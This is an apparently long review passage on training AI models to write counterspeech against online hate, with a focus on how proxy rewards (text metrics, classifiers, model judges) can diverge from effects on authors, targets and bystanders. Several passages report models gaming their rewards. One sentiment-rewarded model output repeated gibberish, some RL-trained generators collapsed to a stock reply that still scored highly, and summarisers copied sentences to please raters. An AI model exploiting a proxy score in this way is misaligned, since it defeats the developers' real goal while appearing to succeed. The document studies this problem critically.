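# Training AI to Write Counterspeech: Proxy Rewards and Measured Effects on Audiences

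## Counterspeech, training rewards and the harms at issue

Counterspeech is a reply or message that opposes hateful speech without removing it. Volunteers and charities write it, and language models now can too. *Understanding Counterspeech for Online Harm Mitigation* (Chung, Abercrombie and colleagues, 2024), a review of 100 papers, presents it as an alternative to deleting posts and banning users that needs no action from the platform or the police. Developers who train a model to write counterspeech need a reward, a number the model learns to raise. They usually compute it from the text of the reply, using a metric, a classifier or a rater's opinion. A reply can score highly without changing anything for the people who read it.

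Definitions of hate speech vary between laws and between studies. The Council of Europe's *Combating Hate Speech* (2022), a recommendation to its member states, covers expression that incites or justifies violence, hatred or discrimination against people, or denigrates them, because of characteristics such as religion, nationality or disability. It assigns the most severe hate speech to criminal law and a less severe tier to civil or administrative law. It proposes counterspeech, along with education and dialogue, for offensive or harmful speech that is too mild for states to restrict legitimately. Researchers seldom follow these tiers. In the studies that Chung and colleagues reviewed, researchers typically found hateful posts by searching for keywords or by taking whatever known hateful accounts had written.

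The same review treats "counterspeech", "counter-narratives" and "hope speech" as roughly synonymous terms for content that challenges hateful discourse in non-aggressive language. Writers can present facts, point out hypocrisy, warn of consequences, denounce the post, reply with a question, joke, or show affiliation, which means building a bond with the person they are answering or with the people under attack.

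In an invented exchange, a local newspaper posts a story about a housing scheme on its Facebook page. A man comments, "Refugees get the flats while our own people sleep in cars. Parasites, all of them." A stranger replies, "Refugees here wait on the same list as the rest of us. The list is a disgrace, but my neighbours aren't parasites." The reply combines a fact, some affiliation (the stranger shares the man's anger about housing) and a mild denunciation. A nurse who came to the town as a refugee reads both comments, as do four hundred other people.

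### Three audiences

The man wrote the hateful message, the nurse is a target, and the four hundred are bystanders, and success means something different for each. In *Counterspeech*, a literature review for the Dangerous Speech Project, Buerger (2024) reports that most of the counterspeakers she and her colleagues interviewed write mainly for the audience rather than to convert the author, which is very hard. By her definition, counterspeech works if it dissuades bystanders from spreading vitriol or leads more of them to respond to it.

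| Audience | Harms a reply might reduce | Variables that could record the change |
|---|---|---|
| Author | Further hateful posts; a drift towards more extreme acts | Deletion of the post; hateful posts or slurs in the following weeks; tone of later posts; survey attitudes |
| Target | Fear, humiliation and isolation; withdrawal from public debate | Reported distress or sense of support; hateful retorts; leaving the thread or the platform |
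| Bystander | Prejudice absorbed from the post; imitation; silence | Likes and reposts of the hateful post; new hateful comments; new people joining in against it; survey attitudes |

Some of these variables are far easier to collect than others. Platforms record deletions and reposts, but a researcher has to ask the nurse whether she felt afraid. If she stops commenting, she leaves almost nothing to count. Buerger makes the related point that a thread may become more civil because the same people are writing better comments or because different people are commenting.

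The same reply can also have opposite effects on different audiences. A scathing reply might comfort the nurse but provoke the man into posting five more comments. Anyone who trains a model on a single reward has to decide how to weigh these outcomes against each other, and leaving the nurse out of the reward means giving the effect on her zero weight.

### How a model learns from a reward

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or a piece of one) and writes by drawing one token after another. As Lambert (2025) describes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the standard method for shaping what it writes starts with fine-tuning on examples. For counterspeech, each example would pair a hateful post with a reply that somebody considers good. Every update makes the next token of the example more probable. The model learns to imitate the examples,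 but it gets no information about which of two replies is better.

In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own replies to a batch of posts, a function scores each complete reply, and an update makes the high-scoring replies more likely. This cycle repeats many times. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, ran two million such trials in a training run. That was too many texts for people to read, so they trained a reward model, a second language model that outputs a score, to predict human choices. 5,000 human comparisons were enough to train it for a simple matter of style.

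*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) describes the usual way to fit one. People read two summaries of a Reddit post and pick the better. Training then adjusts the scores r so that the gap between them predicts the choice:

P(people prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If A scores one point higher than B, people should choose A about 73% of the time, and if it scores two points higher, about 88%. The reward model therefore reflects whatever its raters preferred, including the shortcuts they took in judging.

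Left to raise the score by any means, a model will leave ordinary language behind. Ziegler and colleagues showed this by rewarding story continuations that a sentiment classifier marked as positive. With no restraint, the model wrote the same string of gibberish after every opening they printed, beginning "These These These sound flowed instantly". The classifier rated such output 99.97% positive. The usual remedy subtracts a penalty for drifting away from the starting model:

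training reward = score − β × log(p_new / p_start)

p_new is the probability that the model in training gives to the reply, p_start is the probability that the starting model gave it, and β sets the strength of the penalty. If training has made a reply ten times as likely, the logarithm is about 2.3, and with β at 0.1 the reply loses 0.23 points. The average of this logarithm over the model's own replies is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another.

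Lambert shows that an ideal learner under this rule would multiply the starting probability of each reply by e^(score/β), then rescale the results to sum to one. With β at 1, one extra point of score multiplies a reply's probability relative to other replies by about 2.7. With β at 0.1, the factor is about 22,000.

The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that the penalty keeps the model in the region covered by the reward model's training data, and where the language is known to be reasonable. The penalty also discourages the model from settling on a single output, which for counterspeech would mean the same stock reply under every post.

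A penalty for moving away from the starting model does not correct the reward model's score. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* reports how people judged summaries from models trained under penalties of different strengths. Light training improved the summaries, but heavier training made them worse, and eventually the reward model's scores ran opposite to human preference. This is over-optimisation, which Lambert regards as unavoidable wherever the reward is a learned model. Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, object that holding a model near its start also blocks useful improvement and hides the question of what to optimise. Their method drops the explicit penalty and adjusts the reward to allow for errors in it.

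### How an experiment isolates an effect

If authors who received a reply later post less hate than authors who did not, the reply may not be the cause, because counterspeakers choose whom to answer and may choose people who seem open to persuasion. A randomised experiment removes that choice. For example, a researcher finds 2,000 authors, randomly assigns 1,000 to receive a reply, and uses the other 1,000 as a control group. The groups are then alike on average in everything except the reply, so a later difference larger than chance would produce is due to the reply.

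If the control group averages 5.0 hateful posts after a month and the group assigned a reply averages 4.6, the intention-to-treat effect is −0.4 posts. This compares everyone assigned a reply with everyone assigned none, whether or not the reply reached them. Suppose only 600 of the 1,000 people assigned a reply saw it. People who check their notifications may post more to begin with, so comparing only those 600 with the control group would lose the balance created by random assignment. If the reply affected only those who saw it, its average effect on them was −0.4 divided by 0.6, or about −0.67 posts. The intention-to-treat effect measures what a campaign of replies achieves across everyone it targets, including those who never see a reply.

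Studies measure different things, so researchers often convert effects into standard deviations. A standard deviation describes how widely people differ on an outcome. If it is four posts a month, a drop of 0.4 posts a month is an effect of −0.1 standard deviations. For an outcome with a bell-shaped spread, an effect of 0.1 moves the middle person from the 50th percentile to about the 54th, and an effect of 0.5 moves them to about the 69th. One drawback is that the same drop of 0.4 posts would look like a bigger effect in a group whose members differ less from one another.

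Detecting small effects requires large samples. In this example, the 95% confidence interval, the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data, runs from about −0.75 to −0.05 posts, or from a useful reduction to almost none. A study needs roughly 1,570 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.1 standard deviations.

### From a text score to less harm

A developer who trains a model to write counterspeech using a text score as the reward assumes that people will rate high-scoring replies well, that replies people rate well will change what somebody does, and that those changes will reduce harm overall. Each of these assumptions can be false while the others hold.

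Automatic scores can match human ratings less well as models improve. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* tested ROUGE, a metric that counts the words a summary shares with a reference text. ROUGE agreed with human judges on about 57% of pairs of summaries from ordinary fine-tuned models, but only about 50%, or chance level, when the summaries came from the model trained with human feedback.

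A model can get high ratings without doing what its developer wanted. The summarising models of Ziegler and colleagues learned to copy whole sentences, and raters liked the results, possibly because checking for copied text is a quick way to confirm that a summary is accurate. The gap between ratings and the developer's goal is wider for counterspeech, because the rater is outside the argument and judges a reply meant for someone else, such as the man in the housing thread, who has just been contradicted in front of his neighbours.

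A score may not predict a change in behaviour even if it correlates with ratings and the ratings correlate with that change. If both correlations are 0.5, on a scale from −1 to 1, the correlation between score and behaviour can lie anywhere from −0.5 to 1. Two validation studies could therefore each find a respectable correlation and still leave open the possibility that higher-scoring replies make authors' behaviour worse, which only measuring the behaviour can resolve.

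### What online hate does

*Exposure to hate in online and traditional media* (Madriaza, Hassan and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest summary of the harm, pooling results from 55 studies published up to 2021. In experiments, exposure to hate worsened attitudes towards the groups under attack by 0.41 standard deviations, though the confidence interval runs from almost zero to 0.82. It lowered trust between groups by 0.31 standard deviations and raised depressive symptoms by 1.1, a very large effect, but each of these two estimates comes from only two results. Hateful comments also drew further hateful comments (0.51, again from two results).

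Other findings are correlational. People who see more hate online are more often victims of it, report more violent behaviour offline and are slightly less satisfied with their lives. Causation could run in either direction, since violent people may seek out hateful material. Madriaza and colleagues found no increase in support for political violence or direct effect on hate crimes.

Economists studying Germany reached a different conclusion about crime. Müller and Schwarz (2021), in *Fanning the flames of hate*, showed that anti-refugee sentiment on Facebook predicts attacks on refugees in municipalities that use social media more than otherwise similar ones. Local hostility could cause both the posts and the attacks, so they used the timing of major Facebook and internet outages. Because that timing is unrelated to local feeling about refugees, it helps to separate the effect of social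 media from that of local hostility. Jiménez Durán, Müller and Schwarz (2024), in *The Effect of Content Moderation on Online and Offline Hate*, examined the NetzDG, a German law that fines platforms for failing to remove hateful posts. Under the law, posts became less hateful, and anti-refugee hate crimes fell by 1% for every standard deviation of exposure to far-right social media use. Müller and Schwarz (2025), in *Online Hate Speech, Offline Harm, and the Case for Content Moderation*, conclude that hateful activity online both reflects existing tensions and affects behaviour offline.

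These designs provide better evidence of causation than surveys do, so on crime they deserve more weight than the pooled null result. Their findings do not apply directly to counterspeech, because platforms removed posts under the NetzDG, whereas a reply leaves the post up.

For that reason, a fall in hateful posts is a surrogate outcome, an early and easy measurement used in place of a later or more difficult one. Suppose the man never mentions refugees on the newspaper's page again. He may have reconsidered, or he may have moved to a closed group where nobody argues. Or the nurse and her friends may have given up on the page, leaving him nobody to attack. A count of his posts there would show the same improvement in every case, even while people continued to read his original comment. Counting views of hateful posts would come closer to measuring the harm, because the effects that Madriaza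 and colleagues pooled are effects of exposure, but it would still miss what he writes in the closed group.

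## How counterspeech generators are trained and rewarded

Most counterspeech generators are trained to imitate replies that people wrote for a dataset. Some are then trained further with a reward, which may come from models that score the reply's text or from an outcome classifier, a model that uses a hateful post and a reply to predict how the conversation will continue. Developers have seldom trained a generator on what a hateful post's author, its target or a bystander did after reading one of the generator's replies.

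### Imitating written replies

Fine-tuning a language model on a counterspeech dataset was the most common approach at the time of the survey *NLP for Counterspeech against Hate* (2024). *Outcome-Constrained Large Language Models for Countering Hate Speech* (Hong, Blanco and colleagues, 2024) describes three widely used datasets. Benchmark pairs hateful comments from Reddit and Gab, another social network, with replies by crowdsourcing workers. Its Reddit part yields 14,208 pairs. CONAN covers only hatred of Muslims. Experts from charities and campaign groups wrote its replies, and a language model helped enlarge the dataset. MultiCONAN has 5,003 pairs about several targets of hate. A language model drafted the pairs, and experts reviewed and edited them.

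Hong and colleagues point out that the people who built these datasets did not consider what happens after a reply appears online. Yu, Blanco and Hong (2023), in *Hate Cannot Drive out Hate*, add that replies written on request are more generic than those people post unprompted. Many of the requested replies do little more than call the hateful language inappropriate.

The examples may also be worse than what a model can already write. In *Beating Hateful Narratives on Social Media with Facts* (Damo, Cabrio and Villata, 2025), 26 volunteers saw ten hateful messages, each with one reply from MultiCONAN and eight from language models. They called the MultiCONAN replies effective in 48 of 260 judgements, or 18%. The figure was 66% for an off-the-shelf Llama 3.1 model, and 76% for the same model when it could draw on human rights documents. Ten replies are a small sample of MultiCONAN, and the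 volunteers were judging how persuasive they thought a reply would be for somebody else. Even so, fine-tuning a recent model on MultiCONAN may teach it to write replies that people rate lower.

The ratings also depended on who gave them. Volunteers from a group attacked in the messages rated 43% of the models' unaided replies effective, compared with 53% for the other volunteers. When the models had the documents, the figures were 68% and 71%.

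Counterspeech datasets reflect their makers' assumptions about what makes a good reply. Hengle, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *Intent-conditioned and Non-toxic Counterspeech Generation using Multi-Task Instruction Tuning with RLAIF*, built IntentCONANv2, which has 13,952 replies to 3,488 hateful statements. Each statement has a positive, an informative, a questioning and a denouncing reply. The researchers dropped the humorous replies in an earlier version of the dataset because these tended to be vague or offensive. They also took length as a sign of a thorough answer and raised the average from 26 tokens to 41, so a model trained on IntentCONANv2 will write long replies whether or not they are better. Damo and colleagues instead capped replies at two sentences, citing research that short replies are more engaging.

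Some researchers still train generators to imitate example replies. *Contextualized Counterspeech Can Be More Persuasive Than Generic Counterspeech* (2026) describes fine-tuning a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on MultiCONAN and the Reddit part of Benchmark, then giving it details of the conversation and the user. Others control the style of a reply during generation. In *CounterGeDi* (2022), for example, auxiliary models shift word choice towards politeness, low toxicity or a chosen emotion.

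### Rewards from models that judge text

Hengle and colleagues went further and made such qualities the reward. Their system, CoARL, starts from FLAN-T5, an openly available language model. The model first learns to explain hateful statements, including whom they target and what emotional reaction they provoke. It then learns to imitate the replies in IntentCONANv2. Finally, it writes its own replies, and three classifiers score each one for stance, argument quality and toxicity. Researchers call this reinforcement learning from AI feedback, because models take the place of human raters. The reward is the average of the three scores, after rescaling so that higher is better:

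reward = [ (1 − stance) / 2 + argument quality + (1 − toxicity) ] / 3

Stance runs from −1 for a reply that opposes the hateful statement to 1 for one that supports it, and the other two scores run from 0 to 1. If a reply in the housing thread fully opposes the man's comment (−1), with argument quality 0.8 and toxicity 0.05, its reward is 0.92. A rude version with the same argument but toxicity of 0.9 gets 0.63. A bland reply that takes no side (stance 0), with a mediocre argument (0.5) and no toxicity, gets 0.67, slightly more than the rude one. That ranking may be right for the man but wrong for the nurse, and the equal weights aren't based on evidence about either of them.

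Reinforcement learning changed CoARL's scores only slightly. Applying the reward formula to the average evaluation scores gives 0.757 before this step and 0.774 after it, with about two thirds of the gain coming from lower toxicity. Human judges saw a bigger difference. A panel of 35 people with expertise in language technology or social science judged the final model's replies to be more effective arguments than those of the imitation-only version in 81% of comparisons. However, the panel judged only the text of the replies, and Hengle and colleagues list as a limitation that the system doesn't account for escalation after a reply.

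Direct preference optimisation trains the generator on pairs of answers without a separate reward model, raising the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. Wadhwa, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Northeastern Uni at Multilingual Counterspeech Generation*, applied it to Llama 3. The preferred answers were the dataset's own replies, and the rejected ones were sentences GPT-4o was asked to write in support of the hateful post. The paper describes the result as alignment with human preferences, although no person chose between the answers. Such pairs teach a model to distinguish counterspeech from hate speech, which is much easier than distinguishing replies that work from replies that backfire.

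The results were mixed even by the team's own measures. Compared with imitation training alone, the method raised the score from a model judge from 965.5 to 1,191 in English but lowered it from 894.5 to 873 in Spanish. The paper illustrates the method's benefit with a reply asserting that "the majority of ISIS are not Muslims". The background text supplied to the model says only that other Muslims do not regard ISIS members as true Muslims. The man in the housing thread could easily mock that reply, and no part of the training penalised it for being false.

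Some developers use a model judge's score directly as the objective. *CODEOFCONDUCT at Multilingual Counterspeech Generation* (2025) appends random words to a draft, has a judge score the variants, asks language models to write new replies from the more promising ones, and repeats the process until a reply reaches a target score. *PANDA* (2025) used a model judge to build the first Chinese counterspeech dataset, so any generator that imitates the dataset will inherit some of the judge's preferences.

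### Turning a conversation into a number

An outcome classifier needs a definition of a good outcome. Yu and colleagues proposed a score for the incivility of everything that follows a reply:

S = αU − (1 − α)C

U is calculated by taking the square root of the number of uncivil comments each user posted and adding up the results. C is calculated the same way for civil comments. Because of the square root, comments from several users count for more than the same number from one user. Five uncivil comments add 5 to U if five users post one each, but about 2.2 if one user posts them all. Yu and colleagues set α to 0.8, so an uncivil comment weighs four times as much as a civil one. They do not claim that this is the best value and suggest adjusting it to what a platform will tolerate.

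Suppose that after the stranger's reply in the housing thread, the man posts four more rude comments and two neighbours post one civil comment each. Then U is √4 = 2 and C is 1 + 1 = 2, so S = 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 2 = 1.2. If instead the man posts one rude comment and six neighbours post one civil comment each, U is 1 and C is 6, so S = 0.8 − 1.2 = −0.4. If nobody answers the stranger, U, C and S are all zero.

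Yu and colleagues calculated S for 34,115 replies to hateful comments on Reddit and divided them into the highest quarter, the middle half and the lowest quarter. The cut-offs were −0.20 and 0.22, so the first thread counts as high incivility, the second as low, and the unanswered reply as medium. On average, only 2.36 comments follow a reply, so a single comment usually decides the class. One civil comment gives −0.2, which is just enough for "low". One rude comment gives 0.8, and the thread then needs civil comments from five different people to return to "low".

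The way silence is scored is harder to defend. A reply that ends the argument gets the same score as one that nobody noticed, and both score lower than one that draws a single harmless remark. The score also doesn't depend on who is speaking or who has left the conversation.

The score describes threads well. Two annotators compared pairs of threads, and S identified the one they both found more uncivil in 183 of 194 pairs, compared with 172 for the simple percentage of uncivil comments. But that check only tests whether S captures what happened in a thread, and a reward should reflect whether the reply caused it. Yu and colleagues make no causal claims about the wording of replies. A hateful post that attracts a furious crowd may also attract furious replies, so the two could appear together in the data even if the replies made no difference.

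### An early attempt at rewarding outcomes

Hong and colleagues built on this score in 2024 in an early attempt that used a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, which is small and dated by 2026 standards. But their work addressed the right problem, since most earlier systems were designed only around qualities of the text.

Researchers trained two classifiers on Reddit conversations, each of which reads a hateful comment and a reply. One predicts whether the incivility that follows will be low, medium or high. The other predicts whether the person who wrote the hateful comment will come back without hate, stay away, or come back with more hate. During reinforcement learning, the generator wrote a reply and received 2 points for the best predicted outcome, 1 for the middle one and 0 for the worst.

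Training reduced this reward by the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model, with a coefficient that began at 0.1. At that coefficient, a reply predicted to lead to low incivility would keep 1.54 of its 2 points even if training had made it a hundred times as likely. It would still score well above a medium-class reply whose likelihood had not changed.

Hong and colleagues compared reinforcement learning with simpler methods. They prompted the model for a reply with no further guidance, or for one that would lead to low incivility. They also had it write five or ten drafts and used the classifier to choose one. They fine-tuned the model on the existing datasets and on real Reddit replies that had preceded good outcomes. They then used the classifiers to score each method's replies on 2,843 test cases from the Benchmark dataset.

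| Source of the replies | Predicted to lead to low incivility | Predicted to bring the author back without hate |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request (baseline) | 23% | 18% |
| Request for a reply that leads to low incivility | 54% | 49% |
| Same request, best of ten drafts | 86% | 55% |
| Fine-tuning on CONAN | 23% | 48% |
| Fine-tuning on Reddit replies followed by low incivility | 18% | 35% |
| Reinforcement learning for low incivility | 77% | 71% |
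| Reinforcement learning for a non-hateful return | 67% | 62% |
| Human-written replies in Benchmark | 27% | 37% |

Reinforcement learning more than tripled the share of replies predicted to lead to civil conversation, from 23% to 77%. A small part of that gain came from producing fewer empty replies. The baseline model returned an empty reply in 17% of cases, and excluding those would raise its share to about 28%. Choosing the best of ten drafts did better, at 86%, without training the generator.

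### How much the predictions are worth

Hong and colleagues didn't post any of these replies because they considered that difficult and arguably unethical, so every percentage in the table is a prediction. They also used the same incivility classifier to compute the reward, choose the best of the ten drafts and evaluate the results, so a method that selects replies with that classifier is bound to score well.

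The classifier's accuracy is therefore crucial. Researchers often report accuracy as F1, which combines how often a classifier is right when it assigns a label with the share of true cases it finds. A perfect classifier scores 1. Hong and colleagues cite an F1 of 0.66 to 0.75 as grounds for trusting the comparison. Those scores are modest, and they come from an easier task in the study by Yu and colleagues, where the classifier only had to separate the most uncivil threads from the least uncivil. It scored 0.75 when they kept only the top and bottom 5% of threads, and 0.66 when they kept the top and bottom 20%.

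The classifier that assigned the rewards sorted all replies into three classes with an F1 of 0.46, compared with 0.32 for always guessing "medium". Its F1 was only 0.29 for low incivility, the class that earned the full 2 points.

By a rough calculation, the headline rise in the predicted share of low-incivility threads, from 23% to 77%, would mean a rise in the true share of about 5 percentage points, from 25% to 30%. On real Reddit threads, 32% of those the classifier predicted to be low in incivility were low, compared with about 23% of the rest. "Low" means the lowest quarter of threads, so random picks would be right about 25% of the time. The calculation assumes that these rates hold for machine-written replies and that replies cause what follows them. Both assumptions are generous, because the classifier learned from Reddit users' writing, and training had pushed the generator towards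 whatever the classifier scores highly.

Two results in the table are odd. Fine-tuning on real replies that had preceded low incivility produced a smaller share of replies predicted to lead to low incivility than the plain request did, 18% against 23%. If the classifier had learned what makes such replies work, imitating them should have raised that share, although one pass through the data may not have been enough. The model trained to bring authors back without hate also did worse on that measure than the model trained for low incivility, 62% against 71%. Perhaps both classifiers respond to the same general features of a polite reply and hardly distinguish between the two outcomes.

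Two graduate assistants, who did not know which method had produced each reply, ranked the methods differently from the classifier. They judged 50 replies from each of three methods and marked a reply as effective if it seemed likely to stop the spread of hate and encourage constructive conversation. The best-of-ten replies ranked first under the classifier, with 86%, but last with the assistants, who marked 54% of them as effective. Fine-tuning on CONAN ranked first with the assistants, at 80%, compared with 23% under the classifier. The assistants marked 72% of the reinforcement learning replies as effective.

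The gap between 80% and 72% is four replies and could easily be chance, but the 13-reply gap between 80% and 54% is harder to attribute to chance, even though the assistants initially agreed on effectiveness in only 64% of cases and settled the rest by discussion. Many of the best-of-ten replies were written as essays, letters or scripts for several speakers, which people are unlikely to post under a Reddit comment. The classifier was trained on real Reddit replies, which may not have included any bad replies of that kind.

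The clearest warning comes from a model that Hong and colleagues fine-tuned on Benchmark and then trained with reinforcement learning for a non-hateful return. It ended up producing something close to a stock reply, which the drift penalty is supposed to discourage. Its ratio of different words to total words was 0.01, compared with 0.09 for human-written replies. Across all its test replies, it used only 12 words that did not occur in the human-written ones. The ratio falls as texts get longer, but length cannot explain such a small vocabulary.

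This variant also had the highest text-quality score in the study, 0.87, compared with 0.74 for the human-written replies. The score rates each reply separately for grammar, focus and lack of repetition within the reply, so a model can write the same tidy sentence under every post without lowering its score. A reader who saw that sentence under twenty posts would soon conclude that a machine was writing it.

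The companion variant, trained for low incivility, had even less variety, with a ratio that rounds to zero and no new words. Yet the classifier predicted low incivility for 860 of its replies and medium for 1,917. Because the replies barely differed, most of the difference in predictions must have come from the hateful comments, which the generator cannot change. To that extent, the reward varied for reasons unrelated to the quality of the reply.

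### Work since 2024

Hong's group and its collaborators later improved how they measured outcomes. *Measuring and Forecasting Conversation Incivility* (2024) adds prosocial behaviour to the original score, which covered only civil and uncivil comments. For *Echoes of Discord*, Song, Perez and colleagues (2025) collected 5,723 replies to hateful Reddit comments and recorded what the person who posted the hateful comment did next. That person returned without hate in 47% of cases, returned with more hate in 20%, and did not return in 33%.

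Their best classifier reached an F1 of 0.77 on these three outcomes, far above the 0.46 of the corresponding classifier in 2024. But the hateful comment alone gave 0.73, and the reply alone gave 0.74. Using both added little, probably because the wording of a reply reveals much about the comment it answers. A generator chooses among possible replies to the same comment, so a reward is useful only to the extent that it can tell those replies apart. The F1 of 0.77 doesn't measure this ability because it was calculated across many different threads.

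Song and colleagues also excluded every reply that drew no further comment, because a thread may end for reasons unrelated to the reply. This cut their data from about 76,000 replies to about 22,000 before they selected the counterspeech. A classifier trained on the remaining threads therefore has no examples of silence, the most common outcome. The researchers offer their data for training generators but did not train one themselves.

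Members of the same group next used reinforcement learning with simulated opinions in place of predicted conversations. In *Speaking at the Right Level*, Song, Anik and colleagues (2025) trained models to answer health misinformation, a problem related to hate speech, for readers with low, medium or high health literacy. Half of the reward came from a readability formula and was highest when a reply fell within the range set for its readers. The other half came from GPT-4o-mini, which played a reader at that literacy level and rated the reply from 1 to 5. The generator wrote four replies to each post, and training favoured the higher-scoring ones.

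With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, this brought replies closer to the intended reading level and raised their politeness score from 0.41 to 0.84. The simulated readers' preference score did not improve. It was 0.75 with a well-worded prompt and no training, and 0.74 after training. A much smaller model did improve, from 0.64 to 0.69. For readers with high health literacy, every reply from the trained model was rated 0.75, and the generator can't learn anything from four replies with the same rating. Two misinformation experts read 50 replies from the best model and found that many opened with the same phrase, such as "Thank you for sharing", and that the tone was detached. The loss of variety was milder than in 2024, but it happened again under a different reward.

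Much of the newest work uses an existing language model without further training and concentrates on the material in its prompt. *Assisted Counterspeech Writing at the Crossroads of Hate Speech and Misinformation* (2026) gives GPT-4o-mini a charity's guidelines and an article, and asks for two sentences that rely only on the article. *Counter with Evidence!* (Nath, Kumar and Chakraborty, 2026) splits the job between two copies of a 1.7-billion-parameter model. Using similar posts from a collection of 4,784 annotated examples as a guide, the first copy classifies the post as misinformation, stereotype, conspiracy theory, dehumanisation or a non-factual expression such as disgust. For the first three types, it also writes a web search query. The second copy writes a reply suited to the type of hate, using any evidence the search found. Only the small component that looks up similar posts needs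 training.

This system improved factual accuracy by about 12% and reduced toxicity by about 11% compared with the strongest earlier systems, and human evaluators preferred its replies. Because there is no reward to exploit, there is also no training pressure towards a stock phrase. But the developers still had to choose between designs, and they used these three measures to do it. If the measures are poor guides to what happens in a thread, choosing a system by them has the same problem as training on a proxy reward, though on a smaller scale.

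In *A Multi-Stage Agentic Framework for Effective Counter-Narrative Generation and Refinement*, Kronfeld, Gogawale and colleagues (2026) used a test that comes closer to measuring an effect on an audience. Their agents write and refine replies to pro-Russian hate and misinformation about the war in Ukraine. In a simulated experiment, these replies made the pro-Russian narratives seem weaker, and did so more than replies from an ordinary language model. Unlike the rewards above, this test compares how a hostile message comes across before and after a reply, but its value depends on how closely the simulation matches real readers.

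## Automatic scores and human ratings of generated replies

A score computed from the text of a reply is a useful reward only if it agrees with people's judgement and people can predict how the reply will affect its readers. The evidence is mixed for the first condition and weak for the second.

### What each measure computes

ROUGE and BLEU compare a generated reply with a reference reply, usually one that a person wrote. The simplest form of ROUGE combines the fraction of the reference's words that appear in the generated reply with the fraction of the generated reply's words that appear in the reference. BLEU counts the runs of one to four words that the two replies share and penalises short generated replies.

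Suppose the reference in the housing thread is "Refugees here wait on the same list as the rest of us." Adding "never" gives "Refugees here never wait on the same list as the rest of us", which means the opposite but scores 0.96 out of 1. "Nobody skips the queue for housing" makes the same point as the reference but scores 0.11, because the only word they share is "the".

BERTScore compares words by meaning, so they don't have to be identical to match. A language model turns each word into a vector, which is a list of numbers that depends on the word and its context. The score is the average similarity between each word and its closest match in the other text, so "queue" counts as a partial match for "list". But the score still depends on which reference reply is used. *CSEval* (Hengle, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which these metrics score the less relevant of two replies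 higher than one that addresses the prejudice behind the post.

Toxicity classifiers score a reply without comparing it to a reference text. Perspective, a widely used Google model, scores a text from 0 to 1 for language likely to make someone leave a discussion. In *Beyond automation*, a review of 45 studies, Cosola, Paciello and colleagues (2026) warn that such classifiers can miss subtle harm and flag legitimate content. A scathing reply that the nurse would welcome might score badly, while "Everyone is entitled to an opinion" would score well.

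Human raters usually score a reply from 1 to 5 on qualities such as relevance or persuasiveness, or pick the better of two replies. A model judge gets similar instructions in its prompt and outputs a score or a choice.

### Language models as judges

Model judges agree with people better than the older metrics do. In *A LLM-based Ranking Method for the Evaluation of Automatic Counter-Narrative Generation*, Zubiaga, Soroa and Agerri used a language model to compare replies from different generators in a tournament of pairs. The resulting ranking had a correlation of 0.88 with human preference. For *CSEval*, five experts rated replies on relevance, coherence, aggressiveness and "suitableness", meaning whether someone could post the reply without editing it. A model judge with instructions calibrated on expert ratings agreed with human judgement better than ROUGE or BERTScore did.

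A more recent test on the same data is less encouraging. In *Evaluating LLMs as Judges of Counterspeech Quality Against Online Hate Speech*, Alali, Ocampo and Ceolin (2026) had 12 openly available models judge 1,400 human-written replies, using three styles of prompt. When scoring replies one at a time, no model's agreement with the experts exceeded a Cohen's κ of 0.19, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. Four of the models gave every reply a score of 1 in 47 of their 48 tests.

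Part of the reason is that the experts were harsh. They gave 95% of these replies 1 or 2 out of 5 for coherence, so a more generous judge could rank the replies in the same order and still get a low κ. Rank correlations were higher, reaching 0.42 for coherence. The experts also gave half of the replies the lowest of three marks for suitableness, which is another reason to doubt that imitating existing datasets produces good counterspeech.

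Alali and colleagues also used about 450 pairs of replies to test how well the models could rank two replies to the same post, as a reward has to do. For coherence, the best model reached a κ of 0.25 when it compared two replies directly, and 0.35 when the researchers compared the scores it had given each reply separately. No model clearly beat chance in direct comparisons of suitableness, the closest of the four qualities to an overall verdict.

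Most of the models date from 2024, and the test left out closed models. GPT-4 had agreed with the same experts better than open models did, so a current frontier model might do better still. But researchers still use small open models as judges. *Deconstructing Stereotypes* (2026) describes using three with 8 or 9 billion parameters, including Llama 3.1 8B, one of the four that gave almost everything a 1. The researchers instructed the judges to use the full scale, which may help. To check the scores, they measured how well the three agreed with one another.

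Agreement among model judges is poor evidence that their judgments are right. When Alali and colleagues used two of the larger models to judge which of two replies was more coherent, the models agreed with each other at a κ of 0.76, but one of them, OLMo 2 32B, agreed with the experts at only 0.21. For suitableness, agreement between models reached 0.75, while agreement with the experts stayed near zero. The models evidently share preferences that the experts don't, and one may be a preference for machine-written text. Cosola and colleagues report that JudgeLM, a model built for judging, often scores machine-written replies above ones that people preferred or had edited.

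These results are compatible with the tournament's 0.88, because random errors on single replies cancel out when a judge averages over many. Zheng, Ross and Magdy (2026), in *Validating Automatic Evaluation of Controllable Counterspeech Generation*, found the same with classifiers that detect a reply's strategy. They ranked six language models by how well each followed an instruction to use a given strategy, once with a classifier and once with two experts. They compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, which is the share of model pairs that both rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. τ was 0.97 for denouncing and 0.87 for both presenting facts and pointing out hypocrisy. For empathy and for the reply's stance towards the author, it was not reliably above zero.

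The empathy classifier was more accurate than the hypocrisy classifier on single replies (F1 of 0.81 versus 0.64) but ranked the language models less reliably. Zheng and colleagues therefore recommend checking rankings directly. That advice suits a developer who only wants to choose between finished generators. In reinforcement learning, random errors also partly average out, but the generator learns to produce whatever the classifier consistently overrates.

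### Thirty-six versions of one model

People can dislike replies that rank highly on a combination of automatic measures. For *Contextualized Counterspeech Can Be More Persuasive Than Generic Counterspeech*, Cima and colleagues built 36 versions of a Llama 2 model by varying its fine-tuning data and its prompt. Each version replied to 128 toxic comments from five political Reddit communities, with two thirds of the comments coming from r/politics. Some prompts included earlier comments from the thread, ten past comments by the toxic comment's author, or a summary of that author's style and interests.

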